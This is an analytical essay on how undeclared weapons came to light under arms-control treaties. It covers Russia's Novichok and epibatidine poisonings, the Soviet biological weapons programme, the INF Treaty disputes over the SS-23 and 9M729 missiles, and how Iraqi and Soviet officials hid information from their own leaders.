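Aleksei Navalny, President Vladimir Putin's most prominent opponent, fell ill on a flight in Siberia on 20 August 2020 and was taken to a Berlin hospital. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a nerve agent of the Novichok group. OPCW experts then supervised the collection of blood and urine samples and sent them to two other laboratories. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) reports that Navalny had been exposed to a chemical that blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves and muscles need. Traces of the chemical resembled Novichoks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had recently listed, but the chemical itself was not on the list.

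American officials attribute the poisoning to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In December 2020 journalists from Bellingcat and The Insider used phone and travel records to show that an FSB team had followed Navalny for years, including on this trip.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison on 16 February 2024. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that samples from his body were smuggled abroad. On 14 February 2026, five governments announced in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) that the samples contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs. They called poisoning highly likely and said that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity, since he was in its custody. The United States did not sign, but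 SAN's *Rubio says US aware of reports Russia poisoned opposition leader* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had no reason to question the result.

### Which agent, who used it, and what Russia held

| | Salisbury, 2018 | Navalny, 2020 | Navalny, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Novichok, with the British identification confirmed by the OPCW | Novichok group, with a related chemical confirmed by the OPCW | Epibatidine, reported by five governments |
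| Who used it? | Russian military intelligence, according to Britain | The FSB, according to the United States and journalists | Russia, according to the five governments |
| Does it show an undeclared programme? | It shows at least a small quantity, if Russia did it | The same | Hardly, by itself |

The OPCW's findings on Salisbury and the 2020 poisoning covered only the chemical agents, not who used them or where they came from. Commentators often overstate these findings. For example, FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, cites both cases and says that the OPCW confirmed "Russia's use of prohibited chemical agents".

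The evidence about who used Novichoks is nevertheless strong for Salisbury and for the 2020 poisoning. If Russian officers had a Novichok in 2018, someone had either kept it since Soviet times or made it later. Because they intended to kill with it, it was a chemical weapon that Russia had a duty to declare and destroy.

Thieves could in principle have taken the agent from a Russian laboratory, as the Kivelidi case shows. Britain at first allowed for this by asking whether Russia had lost control of its nerve agent. Russia could have supported that explanation by disclosing the old programme and accounting for its samples, but it denied that the programme had ever existed.

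The size of the hidden programme is unknown. A bottle of poison could come from a small laboratory or a large one, just as traces of North Korean plutonium could have come from grams or kilograms. American officials nevertheless assess that Russia maintains an undeclared programme, with several institutes and a test site at Shikhany, and that its declarations of stocks and plants are incomplete. Part of their case is classified. The US State Department had already declined to certify Russia as compliant in 2017, before the Salisbury attack, and its 2018 report cited the attack when it found Russia in non-compliance.

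The public evidence supports a small, secret capability for assassination much better than it supports a hidden arsenal for war.

### Does an unlisted poison count?

The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what members routinely report and inspectors check. The ban itself is much wider. The convention defines toxic chemicals as those whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". They count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

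A defence laboratory could therefore lawfully hold a few grams of Novichok to test gas masks or antidotes, but the same amount in a perfume bottle meant for Skripal was a chemical weapon, even though no Novichok was on any list in 2018.

In November 2019 the members added four entries to Schedule 1, the most restrictive list, by adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) says the change took effect on 7 June 2020 and covered A-234, which it identifies as the Salisbury agent. The change did not cover the agent used on Navalny about ten weeks later.

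The new entries were still useful. Previously, a defence laboratory with a small quantity for protective research had no routine duty to report it. Meduza (2020) explained that members that had produced the newly listed agents, or planned to, now had to report where, and that OPCW inspections were to follow in 2021. The agents also came under Schedule 1's limit of one tonne per member on all such chemicals held for permitted purposes. The Arms Control Association describes the change as a duty to declare and destroy the agents, which slightly overstates it, since Schedule 1 allows small quantities for research, medicine and protection.

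The listing made it easier to call a hidden stock a breach, because a government concealing one would now have to falsify a specific entry on a form. It did not give inspectors a way to find a stock that the government denied having.

### Moscow's answers

Russia denies all three poisonings. In *Statement by Kirill Lysogorsky, Head of the Russian Delegation* (2025), he told the convention's members that Russia had finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 "as certified by the OPCW". He called the accusations baseless and complained that other governments had rejected Russia's offers of expert analysis. The certification does not show that Russia had no undeclared weapons, because the inspectors certified only the destruction of what Russia had declared.

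After Salisbury, Russian officials said that Britain, the United States, Sweden, Slovakia or the Czech Republic could have made the agent. They were partly right, since Mirzayanov's book had been on sale for a decade and the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said in May 2018 that a Czech military laboratory had tested a small amount of a related Novichok. The chemical's identity alone therefore did not prove that Russia was responsible, but this argument did not account for the presence of two Russian officers in Salisbury.

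Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, also announced that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. The OPCW replied that its staff had added a related chemical to a control sample to check the laboratory's work, and that the chemical had nothing to do with Salisbury.

In October 2020 Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the Navalny case as a "fantasy story". According to Sputnik (2020), a Russian state news agency, the ministry suspected that the two laboratories chosen by the OPCW were also connected with Western military bodies. That month Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts to Russia, but no visit followed. Russia also sent questions to the Western governments involved. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) reported that France declined to help with a Russian investigation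 and said Russia should open a credible inquiry of its own. Russia fairly complained that it could not examine all the evidence, but it could have investigated a suspected poisoning in Siberia without waiting for a German laboratory.

Russia called the epibatidine charge "absurd insinuations" and argued that the OPCW could not consider it because the poison fell outside the convention, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*. That argument is wrong under the general purpose criterion, which Russia itself has relied on in a joint statement with China, Iran and Syria about chemicals for law enforcement. Only three months before the epibatidine announcement, Lysogorsky had complained to the OPCW that Ukraine was attacking Russians with chemicals, "including those not scheduled".

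The epibatidine case is still weak evidence about Russia's declarations. Chemists have made the substance for pain research since the 1990s, and a laboratory could lawfully have held a small amount until someone decided to use it for murder.

In March 2026 the Czech Republic (2026) backed a formal request for Russia to provide clarification, and said governments were still waiting for a credible explanation of the 2020 poisoning. That November, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain told the convention's annual conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the treaty. Britain also endorsed a Ukrainian report that Russia was using riot control agents on the battlefield. Such use would breach the convention, but it would not reveal a secret stockpile, because members may keep these agents for policing.

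At the same conference Russia failed again to regain the seat on the OPCW's Executive Council that it had lost in 2023. It received 46 votes, compared with 65 in 2023, when it fell one vote short, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. No member has requested a challenge inspection of Russia, the strongest tool in the convention. Inspectors might have had to wait 108 hours after reaching the country before entering a site, long enough for a small container to be moved.

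### A ban on germs without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate and required no inventory. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures. In 1991 they added a form on past offensive and defensive programmes. Governments have made a political commitment to submit these reports, but no treaty requires them to, and no outside body has the right to check what they submit. The Soviet Union joined the convention in 1975 and expanded its biological weapons programme while a member.

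### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated this explanation to American audiences, with details about illegal butchers and infected animal feed. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people do catch it from meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the case for the American government, thought the explanation plausible.

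Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue and notes from the autopsies when the KGB confiscated other records. They published their findings with American colleagues in 1993. In all 42 cases the disease had attacked the lymph nodes in the chest, as happens when people inhale anthrax spores.

Matthew Meselson's team travelled to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and asked survivors and relatives where each victim of the 1979 anthrax outbreak had been. In a 1994 article in Science, the team showed that most had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, downwind of a military biological laboratory on 2 April 1979. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. Contaminated meat, the Soviet explanation for the outbreak, would not have produced this pattern. Boris Yeltsin, who was the regional party chief during the outbreak, had already blamed the military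 in a newspaper interview in May 1992.

The map showed where the anthrax came from but not what the laboratory was doing with it. Meselson's team estimated that the release could have been anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram of spores, an amount that a defensive laboratory could also hold.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He said his institute belonged to Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed biological weapons, including antibiotic-resistant strains of plague. Western intelligence services had suspected a Soviet programme but had not understood how much of it was hidden in civilian laboratories.

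Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers suited to testing airborne germs. An employee in Siberia told one visitor that the institute there worked with smallpox, which international rules allowed in the Soviet Union only at another site. Soviet officials insisted that the work was defensive.

Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped to prepare the institutes for those visits. He emigrated to the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek and said that the hosts had hidden the real work. He also described production plants and a programme employing tens of thousands of people. Some scientists doubted his later claims about exotic viruses, and he had a financial interest in promoting his book. But he and Pasechnik were more credible than the Iraqi source Curveball because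 they had left separately, had held senior positions and named places that foreigners could visit.

### The 1992 declaration and the failed visits

On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin issued a decree banning work that violated the convention. That summer Russia submitted the new form on past programmes. It acknowledged an offensive programme from 1946 to March 1992, so Moscow had been in breach for about 17 years. Russia made the admission after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when two governments already had Pasechnik's account, and no inspectorate had forced it to.

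American and British officials judged the form badly incomplete. The US State Department (2025) still describes it as an incomplete acknowledgement and says that Russia never supplied evidence that it had ended key activities. It adds that Russia has since reported "nothing new to declare" each year on biological defence and has criminalised disclosing information about the Soviet programme.

In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to civilian biological sites and, later, military ones. British and American experts toured former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russians visited sites in the other two countries, including Pfizer plants in the United States. The arrangement broke down over the military laboratories. Russia wanted equal access to Western military sites, including some overseas, and the governments never agreed on rules. The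 three main Russian military institutes, at Sergiyev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg, stayed closed.

The United States now assesses that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled", and that Russia has an offensive programme today. The evidence it has published is largely Russia's secrecy, the old Soviet institutes and an expensive laboratory renovation at Sergiyev Posad. A government modernising its defences against disease would also renovate such a laboratory, and American analysts once wrongly presumed that Iraq had weapons because it had lied about them before. The United States also defines a programme broadly enough that research alone can count as one. The evidence that Russia's reports are incomplete is much stronger than the public evidence that it is making biological weapons.

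Russia accuses the United States of similar work in Ukraine. In 2022 it became the first state to file a complaint with the Security Council under the convention, but only China voted with it for an investigation.

### Inspectors with the wrong list

Insiders revealed both Soviet programmes, although only the chemical convention had inspectors. The inspectors spent years at Russian destruction plants without finding the Novichoks, but they are hardly to blame, because their job was to check tonnes of sarin and VX at agreed sites. Mirzayanov had already published what Russia's declaration omitted, but the inspectors could not follow up his account by searching another laboratory of their choice, because only a member government could request that kind of search.

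The biological convention gave no one even that power, but foreign experts still entered suspected Soviet germ laboratories in 1991. They got in because Pasechnik had told Britain and the United States where to look, and because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good relations with both countries. When Moscow no longer wanted the visits, neither country had the right to insist on them.

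## How did undeclared missiles come to light under the INF Treaty?

The INF Treaty gave American and Soviet inspectors a legal right to enter each other's missile bases. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, it was the first arms control treaty between the two countries with such intrusive checks. But inspectors did not discover either of the treaty's two best-known cases of undeclared missiles. In the first, East Germany disclosed in 1990 that it owned Soviet SS-23s. American intelligence agencies detected the second, a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729, several years after inspections had ended.

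### Where inspectors could go

The data exchange covered missiles in storage and at operating bases, along with launchers, support structures and equipment. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* included a diagram of each missile base showing its boundaries. An understanding reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists opened everything inside those boundaries to inspection, including every building.

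Some teams made baseline inspections in 1988 to check the declared numbers, and others watched the missiles being destroyed. Roland Lajoie led the Americans who witnessed the first Soviet elimination, at the Kapustin Yar test range that August. Lajoie recalls in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had complete access to the missiles in their canisters. They took measurements with both ends of a canister open to satisfy themselves that it held an SS-20.

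By 1 June 1991, both countries had destroyed all the weapons the treaty required them to, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the totals as 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles.

Inspectors could not visit a warehouse, forest or army base that was missing from the lists. They also could not enter missile factories, although the Americans could monitor the gates of one plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets could do the same at Magna in Utah. The treaty did not cover bases belonging to the armies of Soviet allies. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, after thirteen years, but the ban on the missiles had no end date.

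Obstruction at a listed site was immediately obvious. In March 1990 Soviet officials refused a request from the American inspectors at Votkinsk, and within days US Secretary of State James Baker sent a personal protest to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990), reporting this dispute, also mentioned that East Germany had secretly possessed 24 SS-23s. American inspectors could not have noticed those missiles, because nobody had listed the bases that held them.

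### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had finished destroying its SS-23s. The following March, as communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe, East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own. When American officials asked about them, they learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s too. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, described these events to Congress that September. Hyde (1990) conceded in *The SS-23 Issue* that without the political changes in the region, the United States would have remained "totally in the dark".

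Early estimates of the number varied. Hyde said local officials' statements had suggested as many as 100 missiles, and a later count put them below 50. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives 72, 24 in each country, and says the Soviet Union had transferred them two years before it signed the treaty. The figure of 72 is probably the best, since it followed several years of American negotiations with the countries holding the missiles.

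The Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23s when it signed the treaty in December 1987, and raised the figure to 239 when the treaty took effect. The 72 in Eastern Europe brought the total to 311, so the revised declaration covered about three-quarters of the missiles.

American intelligence had little chance of noticing the difference. In a 1988 publication, the Pentagon said only that there were more than 75 SS-23s. The Soviets declared well over twice that number, so they appeared candid. Hyde said the United States had been "quite willing to accept" their declaration.

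### Did Moscow have to declare them?

Soviet officials argued that they had no duty to destroy or even report the missiles, because the missiles were no longer under Soviet control when the treaty was signed. The three countries that owned them had never joined the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the U.S. government considered the Soviet explanation probably accurate but unsatisfactory.

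The argument depended on when Moscow transferred the missiles. If it had done so after signing the treaty, it would have had to count them. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times called the Soviet date "unprovable", and Hyde thought old intelligence was unlikely to settle the question because the United States had never suspected the missiles were there.

The American complaint about good faith was stronger. During the negotiations, Moscow had demanded that West Germany's 72 American-made Pershing 1 missiles be eliminated. West Germany, which was not a party to the treaty either, promised to give them up. Soviet negotiators thus treated an American ally's missiles as relevant while their own allies had 72 SS-23s. The United States maintained that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because all SS-23s were to have been declared and destroyed.

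Hyde argued that Soviet officials must have deliberately excluded the East European missiles when they revised the figure from 200 to 239. This assumes the officials who compiled the figures knew about the transfers, and Hyde allowed that Gorbachev and his negotiators might not have known.

Continuing Soviet support was also in question. Moscow said the missiles would carry only conventional warheads, but Hyde reported that this claim had since come into doubt. By 1997 the United States had secured the destruction of connecting sections that would have allowed the missiles to carry nuclear warheads. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons, so any nuclear warheads would have had to come from the Soviet Union. A secret arrangement to supply them would have undermined the claim that the missiles had left Soviet control, but the connecting sections alone do not prove that such an arrangement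 existed.

*Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department history (Ford 2020), says the US government's 1991 compliance report noted American concerns about the transfers. Ford does not call them a violation, although he writes about Russian "cheating" elsewhere. He says the treaty's early problems were all eventually resolved, but this one took years. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed their SS-23s, but in 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had a few and were resisting American pressure to give them up.

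The Soviet Union was probably within its legal rights, but it had let the United States ratify the treaty believing that the SS-23 would disappear from Europe.

### How Russia tested the 9M729

The treaty banned the SS-23 by name, which avoided arguments about its range. This was useful because Hyde gave the range as 300 miles (about 480 km) and the Los Angeles Times gave it as 550 miles (about 885 km). The treaty banned a new type of missile only if it was ground-launched and had a range between 500 and 5,500 km, so the United States had to establish both facts about the 9M729.

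Russia probably began developing the missile secretly by the mid-2000s, according to American intelligence, and flight tests started in 2008. Ford notes that the State Department said in its compliance reports for 2010 to 2013 that no INF issues had been raised. But the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says the Obama administration had begun to mention its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011. The two accounts give this sequence of American disclosures.

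| Date | What American officials disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Concerns about Russian compliance | Members of Congress |
| May 2013 | Concerns about the missile | Russia |
| July 2014 | A violation involving an unnamed cruise missile | The public |
| November 2017 | The name 9M729 | The public |
| By 2018 | Test coordinates, the launcher's designation and the companies involved | Russia |
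| November 2018 | How Russia had disguised the tests | The public |

The 2014 accusation came without evidence or any description of the missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) called the violation very serious "if true", and outsiders could say little more. The missile's name became public only on 29 November 2017, when Christopher Ford, then a White House official, gave it in a speech, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Press reports said Russia had already deployed the missile by then.

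A year later Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained why the violation had been difficult to demonstrate. The treaty let each side test a missile from land to more than 500 km if the launcher was fixed and the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km.

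The long flights could have been tests of a naval missile, and the short ones tests of a permitted ground-launched missile. But these innocent explanations could not both be true if both launchers fired the same missile. In that case, Russia had a missile that could fly beyond 500 km and be launched from a truck, even if it had never demonstrated both in one flight. Coats said that Russia had also been developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and that it probably expected them to provide cover.

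This helps explain why the Obama administration had not published a "smoking gun", as The Diplomat (2018) pointed out. A photograph of a single launch would have proved little, because the United States had to show that the missiles in the two sets of tests were the same. Coats did not publish the evidence for that.

### Russia's denials and the 480 km claim

Coats says Russia acknowledged the new missile only after the United States published its name. Russia then said that the 9M729 existed but could not reach the banned range. Russian officials had reason to be cautious about naming a secret weapon for the Americans, but they could hardly have been confused about which missile the Americans meant once they had the coordinates of its tests and the names of its manufacturers.

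In November 2018 Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov called the American charges "fabrications". He described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017, and that it flew less than 480 km. That test could show only that the missile could fly at least that far, because an operator can load less fuel or end a flight early. The treaty defined the range of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Coats said that Russia still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

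Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. It said, among other complaints, that the MK-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The complaint deserved an answer, because American warships use the same family of launchers for Tomahawk cruise missiles. At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range. In return, they wanted the United States to demonstrate that it could not convert the launchers in Romania. The Americans refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting infrastructure.

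### The missile canister on display

On 23 January Russia displayed the 9M729's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russian officials said that the missile was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not add range. The United States and other NATO countries stayed away, calling the event a publicity exercise.

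Nobody could have checked the Russian explanation by looking at the canister. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cruise missile burns 0.2 kg of fuel per kilometre and has a body half a metre wide. Another half-metre of body would hold about 98 litres of fuel, at 0.8 kg per litre. Ignoring the effect of the extra weight, the added range would be

98 × 0.8 / 0.2 ≈ 390 km

A missile with a range of 480 km could then fly about 870 km. If the same space held a bigger warhead instead, the range would not increase. The two versions would look identical from outside.

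Lajoie's inspectors could identify an SS-20 in 1988 because they knew what its measurements should be. To estimate the 9M729's range, an inspector would have needed to know how much fuel its tanks held, how quickly the engine burned it and how much drag the missile produced. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary for arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could travel. She was right about inspecting a missile on display, but Americans might have been able to make a useful estimate if they could have chosen a missile from a deployed unit and measured its tanks and engine. Russia would have had to reveal sensitive design details, and the United States would still have needed some assurance that other missiles were built the same way.

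### Persuading allies with secret evidence

Coats travelled to Brussels in late November 2018 to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials, as AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018) reported. The following June, NATO's defence ministers called on Russia to return to compliance, which shows they accepted the American finding.

Allied officials could ask questions about classified evidence and compare it with what their own services knew, but the public had to trust the American conclusion. Anyone who remembered the case against Iraq in 2003 had reason to hesitate. The case against Russia gained credibility because the Obama and Trump administrations reached the same conclusion despite disagreeing on most other issues, and because Russia admitted that the missile existed after the Americans had named it.

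Russia knew where it had tested its missile, so American secrecy mainly protected the methods the United States had used to find out. Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information in order to learn those methods. That may have been Russia's motive, but an innocent government would also have asked to see the evidence, so the demand is weak evidence of guilt.

The treaty's Special Verification Commission, a forum for such disputes, met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve this one. The UN disarmament research institute's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (UNIDIR, 2019) concludes that resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technical questions, and above all on whether the parties still want arms control. By late 2018 neither government seemed very committed to this treaty. President Trump announced in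 October that the United States would leave, citing Russia's violation and China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover.

On 2 February 2019 the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal, and both countries suspended their participation. The treaty lapsed on 2 August.

### Debris in Ukraine

More evidence became public in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quoted another senior Ukrainian official, who counted 23 launches since 21 August and two in 2022. A military source said one missile, fired on 5 October, had flown more than 1,200 km, two and a half times the maximum range Ryabkov had claimed.

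That distance is a claim by Ukraine, which was asking Washington for long-range missiles at the time. The debris provides a partial check. Reuters examined images from Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv that Russia attacked on 5 October, and found the marking 9M729 on two fragments. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, said the engine and other parts were consistent with how he expected the missile to look.

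Lapaiivka is more than 600 km from Russian territory, according to Reuters. If the fragments fell there and the launcher was in Russia, the missile flew beyond the old 500 km limit, regardless of what Ukraine's radar recorded. Belarus is much closer, but a launch from there would contradict Ukraine's figure of 1,200 km.

The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, a Reuters report from February 2026, describes ten images of debris from four regions of western Ukraine. Analysts at Janes, a British defence intelligence company, judged it highly likely that the fragments came from the 9M729. Lewis agreed, but noted that the debris also resembled related Russian cruise missiles, which makes the markings important. Ukrainian law enforcement sources supplied the images. Reuters could not verify where or when they were taken, although one of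 its reporters saw another marked fragment in person. One source said Russia fired at least four more of the missiles on 17 February.

Russia's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on either report. On 4 August 2025, Russia had ended the moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles that it announced after the treaty collapsed. The Moscow Times (2025) calculates that the 23 reported launches averaged about one every three days. The launches did not violate the INF Treaty because it had already lapsed.

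The debris supports the American accusation but does not quite prove it. Russia could lawfully have given the missile more fuel or a better engine after August 2019, so a flight in 2025 cannot show what an earlier version could do. It is more likely that the 9M729 could always fly well beyond 500 km, because otherwise Russia must have extended the range of a missile already suspected of having that range, and kept the same name. A fragment from a missile built before the treaty ended would be better evidence. One of the photographed pieces bears the serial number 0274, but Reuters gives no date of manufacture.

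## Did leaders always know that their declarations were false?

Heads of state who sign weapons declarations usually rely on figures from ministries, armed services and laboratories, which stand to lose staff, money and secrets if they report everything. Some officials in these bodies may also be hiding information from their own government. When Soviet data left out the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, even an American critic conceded that Mikhail Gorbachev might not have known about them.

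When a leader delegates work to people who know more about it and want something different, political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. The state is in breach whether or not its leader knew the declaration was false. But a leader deceived by subordinates may correct the declaration after learning the truth, while one who ordered the lie will probably defend it. Some leaders also avoid asking so that they can later deny having known.

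### Why Iraqi officials kept hiding things

According to the Iraq Survey Group's chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam Hussein made the major strategic decisions alone, but subordinates also acted on what they took to be his indirect or implied orders. He had no written plan for reviving Iraq's weapons after sanctions, and his lieutenants inferred from long acquaintance and occasional remarks that he wanted to revive them. Limited evidence suggests that after 1991 he stayed out of the details of dealing with UN inspectors.

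Iraqi officials ordered to cooperate could not be sure that Saddam meant it. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders were already in a bind because both further admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Their trouble controlling subordinates made this worse. She notes that after Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, officials still acted as if they had something to hide. She found that in 2002 and 2003 the leadership was still struggling to make subordinates cooperate, more than foreign governments realised.

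Iraqi officials had practical reasons to be cautious about disclosure. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post, reproduces a passage from a book by Gudrun Harrer in which the Iraqi nuclear scientist Jafar says that Tariq Aziz set four principles for limiting the damage to Iraq's credibility. Following them had the opposite effect, because "one cover-up led to another". Harrer's example is a filament-winding machine, which can make centrifuge rotors. Inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, and admitting it would only have made them ask what else Iraq had left out.

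Officials may instead have understood Saddam perfectly well. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, cites the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who traces part of Iraq's obstruction to the regime's concern for its own security. Inspectors wanted to enter presidential sites and question the security services, and a dictator who feared a coup or an American attack would not want foreigners to learn how his guards operated. If this were the whole explanation, officials should have obstructed inspectors mainly around palaces and security offices. Security concerns explain less well why biologists misreported what they had done with anthrax.

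Much of what is known about these decisions comes from Iraqi prisoners. The Iraq Survey Group noted that many of them feared prosecution and attributed decisions to people who could not contradict them, including the dead. Hussein Kamel, who was killed in 1996 after returning to Iraq, was an obvious person to shift blame onto.

### The anthrax near the palace

Rihab Taha, the British-educated scientist who had run al Hakam, told her American interrogators that her staff had moved some of Iraq's missing anthrax from the plant in April 1991, according to The Washington Times (2005). They took it to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, about 30 km west of Baghdad and close to one of Saddam's palaces. Later that year, she said, they treated it with chemicals to deactivate it and poured it on the ground nearby.

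The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* says that the dumping ground lay within sight of the palace and was surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard, Saddam's most trusted troops. When Iraq admitted its biological weapons programme in 1995, the people involved decided not to mention the site. They later said this was mainly because they were afraid to tell regime officials what they had left there.

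If Taha's account is true, UNMOVIC was right in March 2003 to doubt that Iraq had destroyed all its remaining anthrax at al Hakam, but wrong to presume that the missing agent might still exist. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had gone further in his February 2003 speech, warning of "tens of thousands of teaspoons" of anthrax still in Iraq and saying, "This is evidence, not conjecture" (quoted in Fox News, 2015).

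Another disposal supports the claim that the staff were afraid because they had dumped the anthrax beside Saddam's palace. One of Taha's assistants reportedly told UN inspectors in early 1997 that he had emptied tanks of anthrax into the desert north of Baghdad in July 1991. The staff were apparently willing to admit to dumping anthrax when the site was a desert.

But Taha's staff had other reasons to keep quiet. The survey group concluded that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared. A former member of the programme said this extra production had used about 550 kg of growth medium that Iraq had reported as lost. If inspectors had learned about Radwaniyah, they would have asked how much agent had gone there, and the answer might also have exposed the false production figures. The survey group judged it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared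 anthrax until 2003, but it had no proof that all of it was gone.

It is also unclear how many senior officials knew. Ahmad Murtada, who answered to Hussein Kamel for biological weapons, probably did, though he denied it. The survey group could not establish whether Amir al-Saadi knew. He was one of the three officials who defended Iraq's account before Security Council members in 1998, and if nobody had told him it was false, he did so in good faith.

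Saddam probably did not know about the dumping at Radwaniyah, because keeping it secret brought him no obvious benefit. He wanted the sanctions lifted, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the deception had made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's biological account. A report to his office that mentioned the site would show that he did know. Dead anthrax spores in the soil would support Taha's story about the disposal but would not show who knew about it.

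### What Soviet officials told each other

Documents that Soviet officials wrote for one another at the time are better evidence than prisoners' recollections. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents eight such documents on the biological weapons programme, from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee.

In January 1990 Eduard Shevardnadze's foreign ministry circulated a draft resolution to 15 people. It proposed telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons.

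The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee officials, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft and had no right to disclose the information in it. Secrecy rules thus made it harder for officials to discuss the programme even inside the Soviet government.

On 14 May the American and British ambassadors protested about the programme, using what the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had told Britain. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev and Shevardnadze a letter about it at Gorbachev's request. Hoffman calls the letter's account very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, including to their president. He says Gorbachev's role before that date is unclear.

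Two days after Zaikov's letter, the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave Shevardnadze a paper on the programme during a car journey to a monastery. Baker recalled him answering that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check. In late July Zaikov, who was responsible for the military industry under accusation, helped officials draft a fuller reply at a meeting in his office. On 1 August Shevardnadze's talking points for Baker included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

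Shevardnadze might have been sincere in the car if he had not yet read or understood Zaikov's letter. It is very hard to believe that he was still unaware of its contents by August. In his memoirs he alluded to the episode as "an unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that lying is always unproductive.

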